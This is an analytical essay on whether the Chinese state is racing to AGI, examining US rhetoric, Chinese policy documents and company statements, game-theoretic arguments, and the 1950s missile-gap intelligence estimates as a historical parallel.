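# How mistaken models of a rival's AI strategy have shaped safety and export policy

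## The belief that China is racing to AGI, and the terms needed to examine it

American fears of losing a race in artificial intelligence (AI) to China go back to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, these fears have increasingly centered on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The race-to-AGI belief is that the Chinese state has made reaching AGI first a central goal and is directing resources to it. Many who hold this belief also think the winner would gain lasting power over the loser. Specialists on China disagree about whether Beijing is racing to AGI.

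The most explicit official statement is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), where the commissioners urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. It can recommend laws but not make them. Commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken discussed the AGI proposal with Axios (2025) and were the Commission's chair and vice chair by November 2026, when its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out. That report has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology from chips to finished models and, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), 30 recommendations.

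Other statements are vaguer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The White House wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and contributors to Lawfare criticised that sentence for implying a finish line. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties argued for keeping the American lead at a hearing in June 2026.

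Neither Trump's slogan nor the White House's sentence mentions AGI, and some of Trump's advisers have not expected it soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant a world running on American technology. A person can talk about an AI race without holding the race-to-AGI belief, and such talk is easy to mistake for a consensus about AGI.

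People from AI companies tend to be more specific. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, and shortly afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan. These people may well believe what they write, but they also stand to gain from public money, lighter rules or demand for chips. Transformer has ties too, as its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for work at two of the institutes that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking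 on China.

If China is racing to AGI, every advanced chip it buys brings it closer. The analyst Paul Triolo argued in the Cairo Review article *A Costly Illusion of Control* that fear of China reaching AGI first contributed to the chip export controls of October 2022. If a small lead is decisive, any safety rule that slows American laboratories also seems to help China, as opponents of a California safety bill told voters in 2024.

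### What the prize is supposed to be

Whether China is racing to AGI, and how much that matters, depends heavily on how AGI is defined. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues distinguish the two. They define AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, while superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or field mice. A country could therefore reach AGI by one definition and still lack the power that makes the race frightening. A few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived, though no one has used it to gain global dominance.

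The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", as Transformer points out, and can refer to a system with many uses rather than one that matches a person's abilities. Its use in a Chinese plan therefore does not show which meaning the planners intended.

The prize in a race to AGI would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes its version of the concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 set the threshold at "complete world domination". Supposedly, AGI systems would gain their holder this advantage by doing the work of researchers and engineers, in great numbers and very fast. Some of that work would go into recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next, better generation of AI, so that a lead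 of months might become much larger. Economic and scientific superiority would then turn into military superiority.

Any of those steps could fail. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years and expects rivals to copy AGI too. If they can, "race" may be the wrong word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race needs an end state, so competition over GDP is not a race.

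### Chips, controls and diffusion

Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, need a great deal of it, so Washington has applied pressure by restricting chips through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or supplying listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on advanced chips. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The bureau has added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, to the list, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke noted in The Wire China in September 2025.

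Many critics of the race-to-AGI belief think Beijing is instead following a diffusion strategy, which prioritizes spreading AI through the economy and government over being first to build the most capable model. "Diffusion" has other meanings in Washington. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" limited foreign access to American AI technology, while people around Trump have used the word to mean exporting as much of that technology as possible.

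### Taking the belief apart

"China is racing to AGI" packs several claims into five words, and some of them can be true while others are false.

"China" might mean the state, the companies or both. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the 2017 AI plan and oversees the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body. The best-known Chinese models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, whose chief executives have talked about pursuing AGI. Their ambitions don't establish that the state has an AGI programme, though the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission blurred the difference in 2024 when it wrote of "government-led and ostensibly private efforts".

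A similar disagreement has since come up over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report of November 2026 that their release is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". Graylin thinks the practice grew out of commercial competition, because Alibaba wanted cloud customers and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. But he accepts that the Chinese state can direct such firms when it sees critical national interests at stake. It's hard to infer the motive from the releases, because a company's giveaway and a state campaign could look much the same to someone downloading the model. The committee's conclusion presents an alarming picture of China, but it doesn't depend on China pursuing AGI.

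A government could push hard for AI in factories, hospitals and ministries and care little about AGI in the American sense. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that developers, too, are pushed by industry constraints and Beijing's priorities to compete on things other than AGI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in Transformer, lists efficiency, adoption and physical integration. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a July 2025 essay for an American policy audience, also treats embedding AI across the economy as a separate race.

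The next term is priority. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's demanding standard, an actor races to AGI only if its decisions about frontier AI are driven primarily by the goal of getting there faster than others. A government could fund AGI research and praise it in a plan but still fail that test, if it favored economic growth whenever the two aims competed for money or chips. Claims about resources are easier to check, at least in principle. Alexandr Wang, as head of the AI data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, which received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, had an interest in the answer, but the figure can be checked once someone specifies which spending counts.

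Being in a race also means trying to beat an opponent. The Commission itself listed self-sufficiency in "chokepoint" technologies, those for which China depends on foreign suppliers, as one of Beijing's motives. A country can work hard to stop needing American chips without trying to beat America to AGI. Chinese laboratories also compete with one another for customers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke went further in The Wire China, arguing that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies.

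### Whether the answer would change anything

Would settling these questions change what the United States should do? Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and that some rival is racing or likely to race. They then express the racers' reasoning as payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters: each country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back.

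This is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Racing yields 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if China races. An American planner who accepted those payoffs would race even if certain that Beijing was not racing, so the belief about China doesn't affect the decision in this version of the argument.

The belief starts to matter once racing alone looks worse than joint restraint, perhaps because hurried developers might lose control of what they build. If racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, the planner does best by matching China's choice, and so needs to estimate *p*, the probability that China races. Racing yields 2*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) and holding back yields 3(1 − *p*), so racing is the better bet whenever *p* is above 0.2. The threshold is low because being left behind loses the planner 2 points, while racing needlessly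 loses only half a point. Other invented payoffs would move the threshold, possibly a long way. Still, with payoffs like these, being fairly suspicious that China is racing would be enough to make racing the better bet, so showing that the race-to-AGI belief is unproven doesn't show that it is safe to ignore.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that *p* can change, because American racing raises it and cooperation or deterrence might lower it.

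### Ways of being wrong about a rival

An analyst can misjudge a rival's goals, its capacity, or its response to the analyst's own country's policy. If Beijing mostly wants AI in its factories, an American planner who thinks it wants to reach AGI first has misjudged its goals. DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 exposed an error about capacity. According to Graylin, neither the American nor the Chinese government had known much beforehand about what the company had achieved. After Washington allowed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Chinese government made companies seek approval to buy it, and Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that none had been sold. Anyone who had assumed that China would take whatever chips it could get had misjudged its response.

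These mistakes can be overestimates or underestimates. If the belief that China is racing to AGI is false, people who hold it overestimate how much Beijing wants AGI, whereas people surprised by DeepSeek had underestimated Chinese engineers. The same person can easily make both mistakes. A belief can also go out of date, and Rendall and colleagues worded theirs carefully, writing in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

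A policy that rested on a false belief may still be justified on other grounds. The Commission reported that China is developing AI for unmanned weapons and military decision-making, and one could defend chip controls for that reason without taking any view about AGI. Graylin wants the controls narrowed, yet he grants that they serve legitimate security purposes and might gain time in a war. Likewise, a correct belief that China is racing would not by itself justify racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept all four assumptions for the sake of argument, including that China is racing, and still argue that racing is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, because it makes nuclear instability more likely and safety research less likely to work.

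### An early warning about the race story

Warnings about the AI race narrative are nearly as old as the narrative itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early academic one in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which they dated November 2017, the same year as the State Council's plan. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. The two Cambridge researchers acknowledged that research groups were competing for scarce talent and that China had announced ambitious goals. They warned that people would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They saw these risks in the race narrative as well as in an actual race, so on their account the narrative might do harm even if no race was under way.

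Besides the essay with Loke, Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research on which Transformer based much of its history, so these sources are not independent evidence against the belief that China is racing to AGI. In June, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), also at Cambridge, published a collection of essays whose contributors, including the war historian Lawrence Freedman, question the picture of AI as a zero-sum contest. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling. If Americans act on a false belief about China's goals, China might adopt those goals in response, so evidence of what Beijing wanted in 2025 can't by itself establish what it wants at the end of 2026.

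## What Chinese plans, officials and laboratories say about AGI

Chinese leaders have set out what they want from AI in public plans, which ministries and provincial governments then have to carry out. The most detailed is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), known as the AI Plus plan. Released that August, it gives instructions for almost every part of Chinese life, from crop breeding to government paperwork and care for the elderly, but does not mention AGI.

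The plan's headline targets are for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to exceed a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council didn't specify 70% of what. Its examples of smart devices include connected cars, wearables, robots and AI-powered phones, so replacing a family's old phones might count as progress. *Inside China's mind on AI*, by Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei (2026), describes Beijing's goal much more broadly, as integrating AI across 90% of the economy.

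A shorter part of the plan deals with the supply of AI. The State Council wanted more work on basic theory, new model architectures, better chips and progress on very large computing clusters, and it encouraged young researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories". A government racing to AGI would want all of this, but so would one that wanted cheap and capable AI for its factories. The plan's targets seem to be better evidence of the government's aims. They cover adoption, but not how capable Chinese models should become or when they should overtake American ones.

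Other agencies have since written their own plans. *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026), translated by CSET at Georgetown University, shows that the education ministry based its plan partly on the AI Plus plan.

### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, mentions AGI, or something like it. After encouraging work on agents, robots and other kinds of AI, the planners called for China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This translation comes from a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, which also gives the Chinese text. Another English version has "actively exploring", but the Chinese sentence contains no word for "actively".

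Five-year plans shape budgets and officials' incentives, so even half a sentence about AGI matters. Analysts have explained the cautious wording in different ways. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, takes "exploring" to imply neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one technical route. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, suspects that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling, meaning training ever-larger models on ever more data and compute, is the only way forward. Schaefer adds that Beijing may also be reluctant to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The forum post argues that the planners gave AGI so little space because they don't really understand it.

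Johanna Costigan, who co-edited DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the five-year plan, compared the plan with the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year and does not mention AGI. She concluded that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal, worth including in a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan. The comparison is stronger evidence than the plan's wording alone, because the two documents came out together and the government could have put AGI in both.

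Another passage in the plan comes about as close to AGI as the half-sentence, though Costigan also wrote that the half-sentence is as close as the plan gets. The planners called for "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain research in a box of frontier science projects. The same box covers fusion, quantum computers, a deep-sea space station and lunar exploration. The passage makes it a little harder to argue that Beijing has no interest in machines with general intelligence, though the system is one long-range research project among many.

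### The chapter on computing power

Computing power shares Chapter 12 of the Five-Year Plan with algorithms and data, although VandeHei wrote that it gets its own chapter. The half-sentence on general AI is in the same chapter. The planners wanted to expand the national computing hubs, have government bodies buy computing services, encourage the leasing of computing power and make it cheaper for small firms.

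Very large computing clusters, where developers train frontier models, are the most relevant item for anyone looking for an AGI programme. The planners promised only feasibility studies for these clusters.

Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, thinks the chapter is mostly about getting more out of the hardware China already has. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. Local governments had built data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand, and many state-owned companies kept small installations of their own. The planners want to pool this capacity and send work to idle machines. Pooling helps hospitals and factories that need to run a model more than it helps laboratories that need many advanced chips in one place.

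Beijing still clearly sees itself as competing with other countries over AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute pointed out in the same forum that the plan is full of military metaphors and talk of winning the "strategic initiative", and found it strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan. AI is also far more prominent than in the previous five-year plan, although analysts' counts of the mentions are as different as 30 and 52. But in the chapter after the one on computing, the planners named industrial applications as the area in which to seize an advantage.

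### Reading 通用人工智能

Both sides of the argument over China's goals have to deal with the ambiguity of 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. Its first two characters, 通用, can mean "general" or "general-purpose", and their usual opposite is 专用, "specialised".

In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading policy body, stressed the development of 通用人工智能. An anonymous essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, written in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, describes an article that the party newspaper *People's Daily* published a couple of months after the Politburo meeting. The article referred to the meeting and explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI. It was about systems that can do multiple tasks, and it described general-purpose AI as in its early stages. Party media often clarify big announcements in this way, so the article is decent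 evidence of what the leaders meant.

The believer replies that almost everyone was talking about AGI in the months after ChatGPT's release, and that the Politburo could hardly have used this term without discussing human-level AI. The believer also cites Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. In February 2025, Gao wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The term "strong AI" is much harder to interpret as software with several uses.

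So a translator has to decide document by document, and it helps to look at what the writer contrasts the term with. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its officials to coordinate "general" and "industry-specific" large models, where "general" plainly means general-purpose. The Five-Year Plan is harder to translate. Costigan reads its 通用人工智能 as general-purpose AI, while according to the newsletter analysis both translations are possible. But the same section of the plan deals with general-purpose large models separately, and Chinese companies were already selling such models in March 2026. The plan calls for exploring paths to 通用人工智能, which would be odd if it already existed, so the planners probably meant something more advanced, even if not quite what people in San Francisco mean by AGI.

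### What company heads say

The heads of several Chinese AI companies have been far less cautious. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", according to ChinaTalk. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and MiniMax's Yan Junjie compared the road to AGI with the Long March. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the company was researching superintelligence and "superalignment", which means keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control.

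Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a more commercial reason for pursuing AGI, which he called the company's ultimate goal in early 2025. He said AGI would be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. Since wages make up about half of the world's GDP, he reasoned, it would create the world's largest industry. By September 2025 he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

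These statements show that Chinese ambitions to build AGI are real, and people who describe China as interested only in applications tend to understate them. But Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that no one knows how to get there. In 2026 Brookings still described Liang and Wu as exceptions among Chinese developers, who on the whole discuss AGI less than American developers do. Stating a grand goal also helps company heads attract investors and researchers.

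These ambitions may not reflect the state's. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek became famous. The meeting with Li was supposedly about that year's work report, which went on to promote the AI Plus initiative, large-model applications and AI-enabled phones. ChinaTalk's sceptic infers that if Liang had hoped to win the premier over to AGI, he failed. That is a reasonable guess, but no one outside the meeting knows what Liang asked for.

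Beijing can also steer companies without giving them orders. Charles Sun of Yale wrote in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry had proposed giving domestic products a 20% advantage when agencies compare bids. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips because compatibility with domestic hardware had become practically a requirement for winning large public contracts. These incentives draw companies towards Chinese chips and government customers, but they don't stop companies from also pursuing AGI. A Chinese company might conceivably build it without Beijing ever making it a central goal.

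### State-backed research on other routes

Some state-backed researchers are pursuing AGI too, but by routes other than simply making language models larger. The clearest example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision expert who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded the institute in 2020 and directs it. Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed it. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI.

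In 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures that called for "exploring new paths" to AGI through brain-inspired systems and embodied ones, which learn by acting in the physical world. The national plan used close to the same wording three years later, so the planners may well have borrowed it. If so, "exploring" would express real interest in AGI along with doubt that language models will be enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported similar doubts in The Wire China, writing that most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI.

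Such doubts weaken the race-to-AGI belief but do not refute it. A government that expects AGI to need a scientific breakthrough has little reason to spend all its resources on giant clusters now. It might still want to reach AGI first, and would then fund several unusual research programmes. China's priorities could change quickly if one of these programmes succeeded or if its leaders came to believe that scaling works.

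Other local governments have adopted the term. Anhui wrote a three-year action plan for AGI and co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 teams, while Inner Mongolia held a contest for over 120 companies. But according to ChinaTalk, the details of these local policies were mostly about healthcare, city management and self-driving cars. When the industry ministry made "AGI" a focus of a funding round, the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of around 100,000.

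### The case for a diffusion strategy

The best argument that Beijing is following a diffusion strategy starts with what its officials have to deliver under the AI Plus plan, where the numerical targets and most of the detailed instructions are for adoption. Adoption would also help Chinese leaders with existing problems. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke stress the need to move away from growth based on cheap exports, and VandeHei lists an ageing population, high youth unemployment and weak demand at home. A government with those problems might reasonably care more about robots in warehouses than about a model that outperforms the best American one.

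The state has also held its own companies back. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the public. Beijing would presumably have moved faster if it had believed it was in a sprint.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute made a shorter version of the case in *China's AI Strategy* (2025). Rinehart relied mainly on a Politburo study session on AI that Xi led in April 2025, when the state broadcaster's headline called for an "application-oriented approach". Rinehart also cited the 2024 meeting of China's legislature, where most delegates treated AGI as a distant goal. Both meetings came before the AI Plus plan, which fits the argument well, and the Five-Year Plan, which fits it slightly less well.

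Neither Rinehart nor Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who support this view, discussed the Politburo's use of 通用人工智能 in 2023 or the local AGI programmes, though both bear directly on whether China's leaders care about AGI. Some later versions of the view are more careful. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the Five-Year Plan as prioritising broad deployment instead of focusing *exclusively* on frontier innovation, wording that allows for plenty of frontier research.

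### The Jamestown argument that AGI is central

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that Beijing is combining diffusion and AGI rather than choosing between them. He says that deployment earns money and political support, which help to pay for frontier research. Breakthroughs in that research then give China AI that no foreign government can cut off, and companies such as Alibaba spread it through the economy. If he is right, every target for AI in factories also supports the pursuit of AGI, and the critics who point to those targets have misunderstood their purpose.

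There are good reasons to accept this. Companies learn from deployment, and the revenue can pay for larger models. Xi called on scientists in 2018 to venture into the unexplored frontiers of AI, and in 2025 he called for advances in basic theory as well as applications. Johnson also wrote that AGI was moving from local programmes into national policy. Five months later the term appeared in the Five-Year Plan, which fits Johnson's account better than the view that Beijing was indifferent to AGI.

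But the article's title claims that AGI has become *central*, and much of the evidence for that depends on translation. Johnson says the industry ministry wrote AGI into national industrial strategy at a June 2025 meeting, but the ministry was talking about general-purpose and industry-specific models. The State Council's AI Plus plan calls for companies whose operating logic is "based on AI", which Johnson paraphrases as "rooted in general intelligence". Johnson also connects the plan's milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 to AGI, although they are about adoption and the plan never uses the term.

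Johnson takes Wu's remarks about superintelligence as a sign that the party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. Wu runs a private company, and the AI Plus plan that the State Council had released a month earlier contains nothing comparable. The article isn't consistent about the history either. It quotes 通用人工智能 from the national AI plan of 2017 and later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. (Trivium China called the 2026 mention the first in a major national policy document, which the 2017 quotation also contradicts.)

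Johnson doesn't mention the Politburo's 2023 statement, which is probably the best piece of evidence for the argument, or the *People's Daily* article that weakens it. Both sides cite the Politburo session of April 2025. Rinehart quotes the headline about applications, while Johnson emphasises Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and puts a passage on industrial innovation in a footnote. All the quotations are genuine. Xi wanted basic research, applications and an advantage over other countries, and never said which would come first if they conflicted.

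Johnson is right that diffusion and frontier research can support each other, so a target for smartphones doesn't prove that Beijing has no interest in AGI. But the documents don't support the stronger claim. They show that the government wants to use AI throughout the economy and stop depending on foreign technology, and that it recently added AGI to the topics it would like researchers to explore.

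### The "dangerous fiction" thesis

Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis about the race for decisive strategic advantage goes further than most versions of the diffusion reading. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues much the same in one passage, saying that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain from investment or looser rules.

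The claim that American companies gain from the story that China is racing is a good reason to check the story, but it doesn't show that the story is false, because they would gain just as much if it were true. The contrast between Western and Chinese rhetoric is better evidence, though Chinese officials might avoid talking about a race for diplomatic reasons. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of the party's science and technology commission, has said that China won't engage in "unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as an attempt not to alarm Washington.

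Evidence of Chinese ambition in AI does not by itself refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis. Wu could be pursuing superintelligence, and Beijing could be competing hard over chips and robots, without anyone in the Chinese government planning to use AGI to dominate the world.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction that the story could become self-fulfilling is hard to test so far. A major plan from August 2025 did not mention AGI, while the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 gave it half a sentence. That is what one would expect to see early on if the prediction were coming true. But the Five-Year Plan is much broader and has a section on frontier science, so planners may simply have included every technology they thought important.

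### Since the spring of 2026

Later assessments have not reported a change in Chinese strategy. In September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi, VandeHei still considered the March plan a good guide to that strategy and described Beijing as preoccupied with adoption and state control. That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, publicly warned about AI, but the warning concerned "cognitive warfare against China" and threats to the political system. In October, Rendall and colleagues cautiously reached a similar conclusion about Chinese strategy.

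This is only modest evidence that nothing has changed. VandeHei relied heavily on the March plan, so we can't learn much from the article about what Chinese leaders have decided since. Chen's warning is new, but a security minister who fears AI-driven propaganda might want tighter control over AI, more powerful Chinese AI, or both.

### What silence can show

A government secretly racing to AGI might leave it out of its public plans, so its absence from China's AI Plus plan is some evidence against a race, but not strong evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government in a secret race would omit AGI from such a document 50% of the time, and a government that wasn't racing would omit it 90% of the time. The omission would then multiply the odds against a race by 1.8, and someone who started out 50% confident that China wasn't racing would end up about 64% confident.

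Anyone who counts AGI's absence from the AI Plus plan as evidence against a race has to count its appearance in the Five-Year Plan as at least slight evidence for one. People who believe in the race also have to be consistent. If they treat a document that omits AGI as concealment and one that mentions it as evidence of a race, no Chinese document could ever count against their view, and they shouldn't cite such documents as support.

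Plans are an imperfect guide to what a government wants because they also reflect what it can do. Brookings attributes China's focus on efficiency partly to American export controls and a shortage of money. ChinaTalk's believer thinks Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they had the chips. The sceptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them thinly because no one with enough money was convinced that AGI was near. If the believer is right, Beijing may be settling for a diffusion strategy while chips are scarce, and could change it once they aren't.

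Secrecy would also make an AGI programme harder to run. Chinese plans work by telling thousands of officials what their superiors want, which a hidden programme couldn't do. A secret programme is still possible, since China developed its first nuclear weapons in secret. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, but named two signs that together could change that verdict: the government or major investors rapidly concentrating resources, and a change of tone in their public statements. A secret programme would produce only the first sign.

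## The missile gap and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In the late 1950s American analysts faced a rival that kept its most important programme secret. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and this supposed shortfall became known as the missile gap. Historians can now compare the American estimates with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had. They can make a similar comparison for Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed attempt in the 1980s to build intelligent computers, but not yet for China and AGI.

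### The estimates and the photographs

US intelligence agencies gave their joint view of the Soviet Union in National Intelligence Estimates, and any agency could add a dissent. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, wrote in a 1968 internal review that the worst overestimate of Soviet missiles was made in December 1957. The review appears in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The table shows how the numbers fell. The 1957 figure is for missiles and the others are for launchers.

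| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500, by mid-1961 at the latest | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) | 200, 400 and 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later count of actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The later count comes from an essay by two CIA analysts that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The 1961 figures in the August 1960 row are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

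Estimates of Soviet ICBMs fell sharply in 1961 because the agencies finally had direct evidence. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Photographs from the following summer revealed two ICBM complexes and showed that many other suspected sites had no missiles. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had already reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. The September estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was the first to come close to the true number. The agencies also estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly within reach of NATO targets in Europe. So the Soviets had been building many missiles,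 but most of them couldn't reach the United States.

### From factory floors to intentions

Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint, traces the number 500 to a scare about bombers that preceded the missile gap. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers at a Moscow air display, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from wartime German photographs, then assumed that it ran two shifts and would grow more efficient, and that the Soviets would build a second factory. These assumptions produced an estimate of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American calculations also showed that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy what analysts believed were their intended targets, so the two figures seemed to confirm each other.

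CIA economists then noticed that the planes' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and so on, but never in 15 to 19, which suggested that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten. It wasn't running at full capacity, so the Soviets probably didn't want as many bombers as the Air Force thought. The Soviets launched Sputnik before the agencies had settled the argument. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

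Factory capacity limits how many missiles a government can build, but forecasting how many it will build also requires knowing what it wants. Out of fear, analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy America's bomber bases as soon as possible. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets had instead decided, in about 1958, to deploy only a few of their powerful but cumbersome first ICBMs while they developed a better one.

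Officials had already noticed the problem by January 1960, when Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, told Congress that the agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do as well as what they could do. But the next month's estimate was still 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, about 40 times too high. The low end of the forecast assumed the output of one factory and the high end that of two, so the forecast still depended largely on capacity, and the intentions were guesses. By August 1960 the agencies had not identified any operational launch sites outside the test range. They acknowledged in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had relied partly on "more general considerations" such as Soviet strategic ideas.

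The best evidence about Soviet intentions was analysts' failure to find the tests and construction that a large missile force would require. By August 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs, whereas the American manufacturer Convair thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the expected schedule could take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. The Army's intelligence chief complained in a dissent that his colleagues were dismissing such negative evidence and overestimating as a result. Stoertz later confirmed that the estimators had refused to treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the missiles did not exist.

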